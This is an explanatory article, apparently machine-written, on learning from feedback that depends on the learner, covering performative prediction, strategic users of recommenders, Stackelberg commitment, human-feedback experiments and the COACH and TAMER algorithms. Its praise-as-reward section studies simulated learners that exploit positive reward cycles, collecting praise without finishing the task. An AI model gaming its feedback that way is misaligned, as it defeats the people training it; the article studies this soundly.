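# Learning from feedback given by agents that respond to the learner

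## How feedback from an agent differs from feedback from a fixed process

Learning from feedback means changing one's behavior based on signals about how earlier actions turned out. Most machine learning theory treats these signals as measurements of a world that stays the same. But signals from people, firms or other programs may depend on what the learner does, what the source expects the learner to do with them, and what the source wants. Researchers in machine learning, game theory and economics have all studied this problem, often under different names.

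Take a video service that fills each viewer's home page and learns from how long people watch and which videos they like. Real services use more signals. YouTube, for example, also lists searches, subscriptions, dislikes, "not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys. Now take a thermostat that learns from a thermometer how early to switch on the heating so that a room reaches 20 degrees by seven in the morning.

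Both are learners, systems that change their behaviour in response to feedback. The feedback source is whatever produces the feedback, here the viewer or the thermometer. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its action in each situation, such as "on a frosty night, start at twenty to six" or "after two cookery videos, offer a third". Reward is a number that scores the result of an action, and higher is better. The service might count minutes watched. Loss is a number that measures error, so lower is better. If the service predicted twelve minutes and the viewer stayed for nine, the loss might be the difference, three.

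Supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict from labelled examples, ordinarily looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write that average as Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], where θ stands for the model's settings, z for one example, ℓ for the loss, and D for the distribution that supplies the examples. D does not depend on θ, which amounts to assuming that the same viewers will go on doing the same things whichever model the service deploys.

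In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. The standard theory allows those actions to affect the feedback, as long as the same action in the same situation always leads to the same distribution of results. For example, a thermostat can raise a thermometer's reading by heating the room, but the thermometer reads 20 when the room is at 20, regardless of how the thermostat will use the reading. By contrast, a viewer may watch a video for ten minutes on one service and skip it on another because she expects the second to recommend too many similar ones. She is a responsive source, meaning that her signals depend on the learner's behaviour, or on how the learner will use them, beyond the fixed effects of each action.

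### Drift and response

A signal can change without responding to the learner. People watch more in winter, and a football tournament can draw viewers away from cookery channels for a month. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call this intrinsic drift and distinguish it from performative drift, which the deployed model causes. In the notation above, intrinsic drift turns D into D at time t, while response to the learner turns it into D(θ). In a hospital example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), an ageing population changes which patients arrive whether or not the hospital uses a model, but a triage model may itself change when they arrive.

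Ordinary drift detectors cannot separate the two. As Gower-Winter and colleagues point out, such a detector raises an alarm when the data change and gives no clue to the cause, and both causes can be at work in one stream. The difference matters because the remedies differ. Suppose watch time for cookery falls by a tenth in the week after an update. If the football did it, the service can wait, or retrain on recent data. If the update did it, by filling home pages with near-identical recipes, then recent data record a boredom of the service's own making. A model fitted to them will show less cookery, and the service will then collect less evidence that anyone wanted it. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) makes the general point that each retrained model may set off a further shift, which calls for another round of retraining.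 (Performative prediction is the name for the wider study of models that change their own data.)

A source that responds to the learner can still produce steady data. A viewer who has adjusted to a service's current policy will send much the same signals every week until the policy changes. Sometimes the response makes the learner look more accurate than it is. In a lending case from Fybish and Susnjak, a model marks an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher rate, and the extra cost helps cause the applicant to default.

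Economists recognized this problem early. Goodhart's law, from 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) described a mechanism, now known as the Lucas critique. People adapt their decision rules to policy, so a model estimated under one policy can forecast well in the short run but mislead about the effects of a different policy.

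### Messages, adaptation and strategy

A source can respond by communicating, by adapting or by acting strategically, and the same viewer may do all of these in one evening.

A viewer communicates with a streaming service when she chooses a signal in order to tell it something. For example, she might press "dislike" halfway through a war film she is enjoying because she has had enough war films that week. If the service treats the press as a measure of her enjoyment, it will wrongly record that she disliked the film and miss her request for fewer war films.

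The feedback people give also depends on which signals they think the learner uses. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, whatever the listener did. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. Since the songs came from the same random pool, the gap reflects beliefs about the algorithm, not taste in music. A service that treated likes and dislikes as a direct measure of taste would conclude that the first group had much stronger opinions. Participants who were told about listening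 time also gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than those who were told nothing, although their instructions never mentioned likes, apparently because people already assume that likes count.

A viewer can adapt to a recommender without any message or plan, because she is learning too. YouTube's account of its recommender gives the example of someone looking for Wimbledon highlights in 2011, who clicks on a promising title and thumbnail, finds a fan talking about the match in a bedroom, and then finds another video like it. The company added watch time to its signals in 2012 and saw an immediate 20% drop in views. After several such disappointments, a viewer would stop trusting thumbnails and click less often even on the honest ones. If the service treats her as a fixed process, it will infer that she has lost interest in tennis. If it averages over her whole history, its estimate will fall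 between her earlier, trusting behavior and her later, wary behavior, and match neither. She will then adapt to any correction it makes. The people who upload videos are also learning, and some of them will learn to game whatever the service measures.

A strategic source chooses its feedback to influence the learner. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a platform that recognises only three types of viewer: those who click on horror, on comedy, or on both. One viewer likes many horror films and a few comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform classifies her as "both" and half of her feed is comedy. If she ignores all comedies, even those she would enjoy, it classifies her as "horror" and shows her horror 99% of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she likes 60% of horror films and 20% of comedies. Out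 of a hundred recommendations, she would click on 40 (30 horror, 10 comedy) if she were candid and about 59 if she were strategic. The strategy benefits both her and a platform that earns money per click.

The platform can make mistakes when it uses her data for another purpose. Its records show that she never clicks on comedy, so if it decides to cut back on horror, it will predict that she has nothing left to watch, when in fact she would enjoy one comedy in five. Cen and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour a platform collects under one algorithm does not reliably predict behaviour under another. They also show that giving the platform a richer set of viewer types can lower its payoff, which could not happen if viewers clicked on whatever they liked. These problems can arise without any ill will on her part. The dissertation *Learning from an unknown environment* studies a self-interested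 source that is not trying to harm the learner, and finds conditions in which such a source does best by revealing what it knows.

How often users behave strategically is disputed. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects little of it, because most people just pick the video they most want to see, though someone who believed the service was pushing content regardless of her interests might take steps against it. The music experiment is evidence against the claim about most people. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, so they seem to have given up some listening to train the algorithm. Nearly half of all participants also reported strategising on the platforms they normally use. Participants spent only ten minutes on an unfamiliar player, with the instructions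 fresh in mind, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is on a real service. But it does give designers reason to check for strategic behaviour before assuming there is none.

### Commitment and regret in a small game

Game theory has exact terms for this problem. The payoffs below come from an example in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), with its two abstract players replaced by the video service and a viewer. In each cell, the first number is the service's payoff and the second is the viewer's.

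| | Viewer holds back her likes | Viewer likes freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Service floods her page with whatever she liked** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Service keeps her page mixed** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

An agent's best response is the action that is best for it, given what the others do. Flooding is the service's best response whatever the viewer does, since it always earns one point more. The viewer can work this out, and her best response to flooding is to hold back. Neither side can then gain by changing its action alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, in which the service earns 1.

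Suppose instead that the service commits to a mixed page in a way the viewer can see and trust. Her best response is now to like freely, and the service earns 2. This is Stackelberg play, in which one side commits first and the other best-responds. The commitment has to be absolute because, once she is liking freely, the service could earn 3 by flooding her page, and if she suspects that it will, she will hold back again.

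The service can do better still by flooding on a random share p of days without saying which. Liking freely then earns her 1 − p on average and holding back earns her p, so she likes freely if p is below one half. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and the service averages 2.5 if she likes freely but only 0.5 if she holds back. The Stackelberg value is what a player earns by committing first when the other side then best-responds. Its usual definition, which *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) uses, assumes that the other side breaks ties in the committing player's favour. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this fragility is typical. Outside special cases, the best commitment is either a single fixed action and stable, or randomised and unstable. In this table, the service can avoid depending on the tie-break by flooding on 49% of days, which earns it 2.49 on average and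 makes liking freely the better choice for her.

Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give the general rule that a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the leader earns the same either way. The service gains from commitment here because its interests and the viewer's partly overlap.

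A learner that studies only its own logs can miss this. The standard measure of performance is regret, which is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned against the same record of play. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks to zero. Suppose the service keeps the page mixed for a hundred days while the viewer likes freely. It earns 200. Flooding would have earned 300 against the same likes, so the service's regret is 100. If it instead floods for a hundred days while she holds back, it earns 100. Its regret is zero, because a mixed page would have earned nothing against a viewer who holds back. Flooding therefore has lower regret than the mixed page, even though it earns half as much.

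The calculation would be sound for a thermometer, because its readings would have followed the same rule. But for the viewer, it includes 300 points that the service could never have collected, because she would have stopped liking things. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) proves that the conflict can be unavoidable. In one of its games, every nearly optimal commitment leaves the leader with regret that grows in proportion to the length of play. A variant called policy regret corrects for this by counting how the other side would have reacted, though it is harder to estimate.

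### The order of work

Anyone who trains or evaluates such a learner should first test whether the feedback depends on the learner. If it does not, ordinary methods are enough and the remaining steps are unnecessary. If it does, the next step is to interpret the signals, since a "dislike" that means "not tonight" should not be counted as a low score. It is safe to update the learner only after that, with a method that allows for data, or a counterpart, that will change in response. Updating on people's feedback also gives them a way to steer the learner, so it needs protection that limits what they can gain by doing so. The last step is to check whether the learner has been influencing the people who evaluate it.

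## Testing whether the feedback depends on the learner

To test whether feedback depends on the learner, researchers can compare how a source judges the same thing, such as a song, a search result or one step by a robot, in two situations. The situations differ only in how the learner has been behaving or in what the source believes about how the learner will use the signal. Let s be the signal, x the thing judged, θ the learner's settings and k the source's beliefs about the learner. Treating feedback as a measurement means assuming that P(s | x, θ, k), the probability of each signal, depends only on x. The test holds x fixed, changes θ or k, and checks whether the signals differ by more than chance would explain.

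A service's ordinary logs rarely allow this comparison, because the videos, the viewers and the month all change along with the recommender. Letting viewers choose their version doesn't help either, since those who opt in to a new recommender are probably already keener on the service. The best remedy is to assign the versions at random.

### Changing how the learner has behaved

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran an unusually clean version of the test with a virtual dog. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train the dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through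 the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them.

After every step, the participant moved a slider that started in the middle, at "do nothing". One side stood for praise and treats, the other for scolding and a mild electric shock, and the researchers coded the positions from −50 to +50. Each participant trained a dog for three episodes. The dog was in fact following a script. For the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, and in the third it always took the alright route. The first step of the third episode was therefore the same step from the same square for everyone. It drew these ratings:

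| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, and the others tended to punish it. The three groups differed overall (p < 0.01 on a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks). The bad-dog group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple tests), but the alright and good groups did not differ reliably from each other. Each group's ratings also differed from zero on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, though the evidence is weakest for the bad-dog group (p < 0.05, one-sided). That group's mean rating is well below its median, so some of its members must have punished the step quite hard.

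Earlier studies had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the trainers could be reacting to the learner's progress or could be tired. Tiredness is a poor explanation for the dog result, because everyone rated the step at the start of their third episode. Also, a tired trainer might leave the slider near zero but has no reason to swap punishment for praise.

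The experiment gives stronger evidence that past behaviour affects feedback than it does for any formula describing how. The next section covers COACH, a learning algorithm the researchers built on one such formula. If people had rated only the change from what the dog did before, the alright group should have stayed near zero, since its dog was repeating itself, and the good group should have been the harshest. The alright group had the lowest mean, though the gap between the two groups is within the noise. Perhaps people lose patience with a dog that keeps making the same mistake. The design also can't separate the effect of what participants saw from the effect of what they were told, because the researchers both described the dog as bad and showed it behaving badly. The paper does not give the number of participants alongside these results.

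### Changing what the source believes

In their music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues played everyone random songs and varied only what participants believed about the learner. They recruited 750 people, then excluded 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme values. They crossed the three messages (likes count for more, listening time counts for more, or nothing new) with two incentive conditions, making six groups. They told half the participants that the system would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical taste of the general population. The first session gave a baseline for each person.

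The paper's headline figure is that people told that likes and dislikes counted used them 1.9 times as much as people told that listening time counted, though the group means give a ratio closer to 1.8. The researchers had pushed these two groups in opposite directions. People told about likes used only 2.9 more likes and dislikes than people told nothing new. Much of the gap between the first two groups comes from the drop in likes and dislikes among people told about listening time.

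The results could reflect experimenter demand, meaning that participants guess what the researcher wants and supply it. For example, someone who hears that likes matter may press "like" to be helpful. Cen and colleagues give three replies to this objection. First, each participant saw only one version of the incentive condition, and neither version explained how the algorithm worked. Yet the promise of recommendations raised likes, fast skips and clicks on the player's other buttons, which no instruction had mentioned. Second, likes dropped after the message about listening time, though nobody had asked for that. Third, people who heard about likes also varied their listening times less, although they report p = 0.06 for that effect.

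Their third reply is that people of different ages reacted differently, which a demand effect should not produce. The promise of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more for older participants. This reply seems to me the weakest of the three, because the difference in fast skips was the only age difference to reach significance (p = 0.03), and younger and older people might well try to please a researcher in different ways.

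One result, described in the paper as surprising, leaves some room for the objection. If people pressed "like" purely to get better recommendations, the message about likes should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, but the experiment found no reliable sign of this. One explanation offered in the paper is that people already think of likes as the best way to shape recommendations, so those with an incentive pressed the button more whatever the message said. Habit or compliance could also explain part of the result. Either way, a service can't treat its likes as a plain measurement of taste. The motive matters more for predicting what users will do when nobody has told them which signals count.

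The survey afterwards asked whether people ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% of the answers described definite strategising, 28% described none and 25% were unclear. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied a lot between them, with standard deviations of 19, 16 and 21 percentage points for the three shares. The question also gave examples of strategising, which may have encouraged people to say yes. The answers suggest that the behaviour is common, but 47% is a very rough estimate.

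### Separating drift from response on a live service

A live service can't stop tastes from changing while it runs a test. It can, however, keep a concurrent holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old model while the others get the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the people who saw a certain cookery video last month liked it, when everyone was on the old model. This month the figure is 27% in the holdout and 34% under the new model. Then:

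- drift = 0.27 − 0.30 = −0.03
- response = 0.34 − 0.27 = +0.07
- total change = 0.34 − 0.30 = +0.04

A team that compared only this month's new model with last month's old one would measure the +0.04 and miss almost half of the response. If interest in cookery had fallen by 0.07 instead, the team would have measured no change.

The test also needs a large enough sample. With 5,000 viewers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the response runs from about 0.05 to 0.09. With 200 in each, it runs from about −0.02 to 0.16, so the team could not rule out a response of zero.

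The calculation also assumes that similar viewers saw the video in both groups. A better model might show it to keener cooks, which would raise the like rate even if every viewer behaved as before. To prevent this, the service can pick a few probe videos and show them to randomly chosen viewers in both groups, in the same slot on the page, whatever the two models recommend. Any remaining gap in like rates comes from the rest of the page or from what viewers have come to think of the service. The team should also freeze the old model during the test. If it retrains on data from viewers who have the new model, the two groups will become more alike and the measured response will shrink.

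The holdout can't show why viewers responded. To find out, the service could adapt the music experiment and tell a random half of each group that likes will count for more. If the message changes how people rate the probe videos, at least some of them are choosing their likes with the algorithm in mind.

### Measuring how far a platform can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a general measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithm:

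P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of users and F the set of changes the firm could make. For a user u, z(u) is the data that user produces now, and z_f(u) is what the user would produce if the firm made change f. The function dist measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are, and the sum runs over all users. Performative power is the largest average shift in users' data that any change in F could cause. Testing one change gives a lower bound, because another might shift the data more. In the cookery example, moving everyone to the new model would change the chance of a like by at least 0.07 on average, so the service's performative power over likes for that video is at least 0.07.

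To show that existing data can supply such a bound, Hardt and colleagues took an estimate from a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Placing an ad in the first slot instead of the second changed its clicks by 0.0048 per impression (one appearance of the ad), which is 21% of the second slot's average of about 0.0233. Treating this as a bound on the search engine's power over all its users requires assuming that the ads one person sees do not affect what another person clicks on.

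Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, directly measured how a search result's position affects clicks, without help from the search companies. They wrote a browser extension, which 85 people used between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension randomly left the results alone or rearranged them. They collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. Swapping the top two results cut the share of clicks on Google's first choice from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third lowered that share by 27 percentage points.

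The first result got the most clicks on average under every arrangement, so logs from any one ranking would have made that ranking look right. Relevance also mattered, since Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did when placed there. The random swaps were needed to show how much of the first result's lead came from its position.

A searcher can show position effects without being a responsive source. Someone who clicks on the top result because they see it first needs no view about how Google uses clicks, and would do the same on any search engine with the same layout. Performative power includes these fixed effects of an action as well as responses to the learner. A team that finds a large value still has to test for responses to the learner, by keeping the page the same and changing what people believe about how their clicks are used.

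Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain regularity conditions, a model fitted to current data does worse than the best possible model by at most a constant times P. So if P is close to zero, ordinary training is good enough. But this guarantee needs an upper limit on P, and experiments give lower limits. A small measured effect shows only that the changes the team tried don't move people much. In practice, the team can address this by testing the biggest changes it might deploy.

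### Testing at a decision threshold

Where nobody has run an experiment, researchers can sometimes use a cut-off instead. People who score just above or below it are nearly alike, but the system treats them differently, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off is probably an effect of the treatment. The search-advertising estimate came from this method, called a regression discontinuity design.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an early-warning system that Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023 to predict which students would finish high school on time. The department trained new models every year on the records of earlier students. If the system worked as intended, its warnings would often turn out to be wrong, because schools would help the students it flagged as high risk and those students would graduate. Later models would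 then learn that similar students were at fairly low risk, and might stop flagging students who still needed the help.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether the risk labels that a prediction system gave students affected graduation. The system estimated each student's probability of graduating on time, with a margin of about 0.03 on either side. It labelled a student high-risk if the whole range was below 0.785, low-risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate-risk otherwise. The researchers compared students whose ranges had upper ends within 0.01 of 0.785, using only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

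Labeling students high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 (p = 0.17, with 1,888 students). For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1 (p = 0.38, with 2,746 students). Doubling the width of the window around the cut-off reduced the first estimate to 2.4 points. The design seems sound, as students on either side of the cut-off had similar backgrounds and their scores did not bunch there.

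The study therefore found no reliable effect, but it would probably have missed a modest one. With this much noise, a true effect of 4.8 points would reach significance only a little more than a quarter of the time. The 2023 estimates are compatible with a jump of eleven points at the cut-off and with no jump at all. They do not establish that the likelihood of graduation jumps there, although *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites the Wisconsin research as showing this. The estimates also describe only students near the cut-off, and the effect on a student at much higher risk could be quite different.

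Perdomo and colleagues also tried a second method, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. If the system's predictions change what happens to students, then knowing the prediction should improve a forecast of graduation, even one that already uses all the data behind the prediction. They trained one model with the system's predictions as extra inputs and one without. The two models ranked students by their chance of graduating almost equally well, scoring 0.863 and 0.862 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

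This is weak evidence of no effect. The method needs students with the same data but different predictions. Within any one year, the system gave the same prediction for the same data, so the only variation came from the yearly retraining. A team that expects to run this test later can prepare by recording every prediction and adding a little randomness to some of them, two of the conditions Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss.

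### False positives and false negatives

Fatigue produces a false positive when the new version always comes second. A listener who has been rating songs for an hour may press fewer buttons whatever the learner does, so the comparison should be between people at the same point in a session. Knowing that they are in an experiment can also change how people respond, much as experimenter demand does. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded each person's clicks from the first four days, when that person would have been most aware of taking part. Their browser extension also hid each page while rearranging it, which took around 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice.

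Spillover can hide a real response, because the control group changes too. The search experiment assumed that the arrangement of results in one search does not affect how a person behaves in the next. That is plausible for small swaps. (The researchers avoided larger ones partly because an experiment on Bing, in the European Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week because it made the results noticeably worse.) But if someone gradually learns to distrust the top result, they will click on it less in every arrangement, and comparing arrangements will miss most of the change. To detect a loss of trust, the experimenter has to keep each person on one version throughout. People who upload videos react to the service as a whole, so a test of their response may have to compare entire regions, which leaves far fewer units in the experiment.

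Cen and colleagues note that listeners who were not promised recommendations may still have strategised out of habit, because they do so on Spotify, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Averages can also hide responses that go in opposite directions. If half the viewers like more videos under a new model and half like fewer, the mean may not change. The team can look for such responses in the spread of the signals and in groups of users it chose before seeing the data.

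Some responses are also too slow for a short test to detect. A viewer can start pressing "like" more often within minutes of reading a message, but may take months to stop trusting thumbnails. In Wisconsin, any effect of a warning would have taken years to appear in the training data, because the department had to wait for students to reach graduation age. The model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

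A team that finds no response should also report the confidence interval and the length of the test. If the interval for the cookery video ran from −0.01 to +0.01 after three months, the team could reasonably treat likes as a fixed measurement for now and test again after the next big change to the model. An interval from −0.07 to +0.12 after a week would justify only a longer test. Where a holdout is impossible, the team can use successive retrainings to make a rough estimate of feedback strength, meaning how far outcomes move when the prediction moves by one unit (see the section on retraining).

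## Interpreting praise, criticism and correction

Once a test has shown that feedback depends on the learner, the designer has to decide what each signal means. Suppose a woman gives her dog a biscuit for a step along the garden path. The dog could treat the biscuit as a reward, as a label that marks the step as correct, as a comment that the step beat its usual behaviour, or as a message she chose because of what the dog would conclude from it. Each reading leads to a different update:

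| Reading | What praise for a step means | What the learner does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The step earned something worth having | Looks for the behaviour that collects the most praise over time |
| Label | The step is what the teacher wants here | Puts more weight on every target policy that includes the step |
| Advantage | The step was better than the learner's current average | Makes the step more likely, in proportion to the praise |
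| Teaching message | The teacher expected this signal to be informative | Works out which goals would lead a teacher to pick this signal over others |

The reward and label readings produce the same behaviour if the learner has only one choice to make, such as which of two levers to press, but different behaviour when a task takes several steps.

### Praise as a reward

A learner that treats praise as reward tries to collect as much of it as possible. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it makes this update:

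Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [f + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here f is the feedback, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how fast new evidence replaces old, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. Because of the γ term, the learner will accept a scolding now for more praise later. This is useful when the rewards are points in a game but causes problems when they are a person's comments.

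Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, built a task that shows the problem. A virtual dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid, and its house is in the top-right corner. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top, and a garden fills the other four tiles.

Suppose a teacher gives the dog +1 for each correct step and −1 for each incorrect one. Walking straight home earns 4 and ends the day. But the dog can also walk in a loop, going up twice, right, down into the garden, down again, and left out of the garden to where it started. This loop earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the dog can repeat it. With ten steps a day, one loop followed by the walk home earns 6. With no limit on steps and little discounting, the dog earns most by never going home. A loop that gives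 the learner a net positive reward for returning to where it began is called a positive reward cycle.

A teacher could break the cycle by praising only arrival at the house, or by punishing wrong turns more heavily. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who rewarded arrival and punished steps into the garden or back along the path. This teacher succeeded with every type of learner they tried. People mostly do not teach this way. In one experiment, 39 participants rated single steps by 24 dogs on a slider that ran from an electric shock to treats. They also judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and praise to nothing. By those judgments, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would choose to repeat. The six-step loop earned an average total of 1.20, with each step rated from −1 to +1.

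Praise is arguably a message and a biscuit a reward, so a scale that mixes them could confuse the two. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one group only physical signals (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another only verbal ones. The results barely differed, with 36 of 40 people in one group and 35 of 40 in the other producing cycles. The experiments in *Punishment* support a similar conclusion, since people expected a punishment that carried a message but imposed no loss to work as well as one that imposed a loss.

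Participants also failed to adapt when a learner exploited them. In three further experiments, each with 180 people, they trained simulated dogs or children for ten game days. Some learners treated feedback as labels, and people could teach them the whole route. Learners that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but tended to collect praise there instead of going into the house, and their teachers did not cut the praise. In the first of these experiments, learners that planned ahead, and so were better at finding reward, were harder to train than those that learned by trial and error.

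These results are stronger evidence against the reward reading than for the label reading. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their pattern of ratings. Fifteen labelled actions as right or wrong. Another 16 rated the tile the dog stepped onto, so they praised the dog for walking along the path even when it was heading the wrong way.

A later experiment, reported in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), found a task on which label learners do badly. People had to teach a dog in a corridor of four tiles to head for the door at the right-hand end, whichever tile it was on. The dog started beside the door, so the teacher first had to send it the wrong way. People succeeded with about half of the dogs that ignored future reward (γ = 0), but with only 22% to 25% of those that valued it highly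 (γ = 0.9), which fits the earlier findings. However, they also succeeded with only 26% to 33% of the label learners. An ideal teacher would have needed 11 steps on average with any of these learners, so the differences come from how people teach.

The label learners probably suffered because they gave old feedback as much weight as new. One added up the feedback for each action, so it would take more than three full punishments to outweigh three treats for walking left. The learner with γ = 0 had a learning rate of 0.9, so three treats would raise its estimate to 0.999 and a single punishment would then lower it to −0.80. A label learner treats the right action as fixed, but teachers in the corridor had to praise steps that they would later want to stop.

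### Praise relative to current behaviour

The advantage reading allows for such reversals. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the learner's current average behaviour in that situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) now stands for the total reward if the learner takes the action and then carries on with its current policy. π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes it. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. A teacher whose feedback equals the advantage would give these signals:

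| Learner's current habit | Average, V | Worst action (0) | Middle action (5) | Best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes each a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always takes the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action earns +5 from a teacher when the learner always takes the worst action, and −5 once the learner always takes the best, even though the middle action's value has not changed. Praise for the best action falls from +10 to zero as the learner adopts it. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers use both patterns deliberately, rewarding a rough attempt at first and punishing it later, and tapering off praise for a habit the animal has mastered. Trainers also scale feedback to the size of the improvement, which the advantage does by definition.

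People follow this formula only loosely. In the dog-training experiment described earlier, ratings of the same step changed sign depending on the dog's past behaviour, roughly as the formula predicts. Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog designed to improve and then walk the route perfectly for seven days. Praise for the steps before the last one fell by about 0.05 a day but was still around 0.43 on day 12, when the advantage of a mastered step would be zero. People's feedback seems to lie between a label and an advantage.

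### COACH, and how TAMER can unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage reading into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each piece of feedback f, it changes the learner's settings θ by:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ makes the action more likely. Praise moves the parameters that way, and criticism moves them the opposite way. The rule divides by π(s, a) because the learner takes common actions more often, which would otherwise give them more updates. Unlike Q-learning, COACH does not estimate future praise, so it relies on the trainer to judge an action's later effects.

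COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, if the average feedback for each action equals Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be anything that does not depend on the action. The advantage is the case where v(s) = V(s). The choice of v(s) does not matter because the average update in one situation is proportional to Σ f ∇π(s, a), where f is the feedback for action a. Adding a constant c to all the feedback adds c Σ ∇π(s, a), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. A trainer who is equally generous about every action therefore does not bias the result on average, but one who is lenient only about certain actions does.

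*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows that the original COACH algorithm leaves out the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. As a result, COACH can estimate expected reward incorrectly and perform poorly. A corrected version, E-COACH, converges whether the trainer gives rewards, feedback on the policy or advantages. Designers have good reason to prefer it when they can't tell in advance which kind a trainer will give.

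To test COACH outside a grid, MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer pressed buttons worth +1, +4 or −1. Because people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, COACH credited each press to the movement about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also gave some credit to movements before that, using an eligibility trace, which is a fading record of recent actions. For the +1 and −1 buttons, the credit fell to about a fifth within a second. For the +4 button, it fell so slowly that a movement from a minute earlier still got more than 80% of the full credit, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once.

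The robot learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot would find the cylinder without the ball.

The baseline was TAMER, an earlier method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone. TAMER estimates how much feedback each action will receive and picks the action with the highest estimate. This approach assumes that feedback does not depend on the learner's policy. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget what it had already learned as it learned new things.

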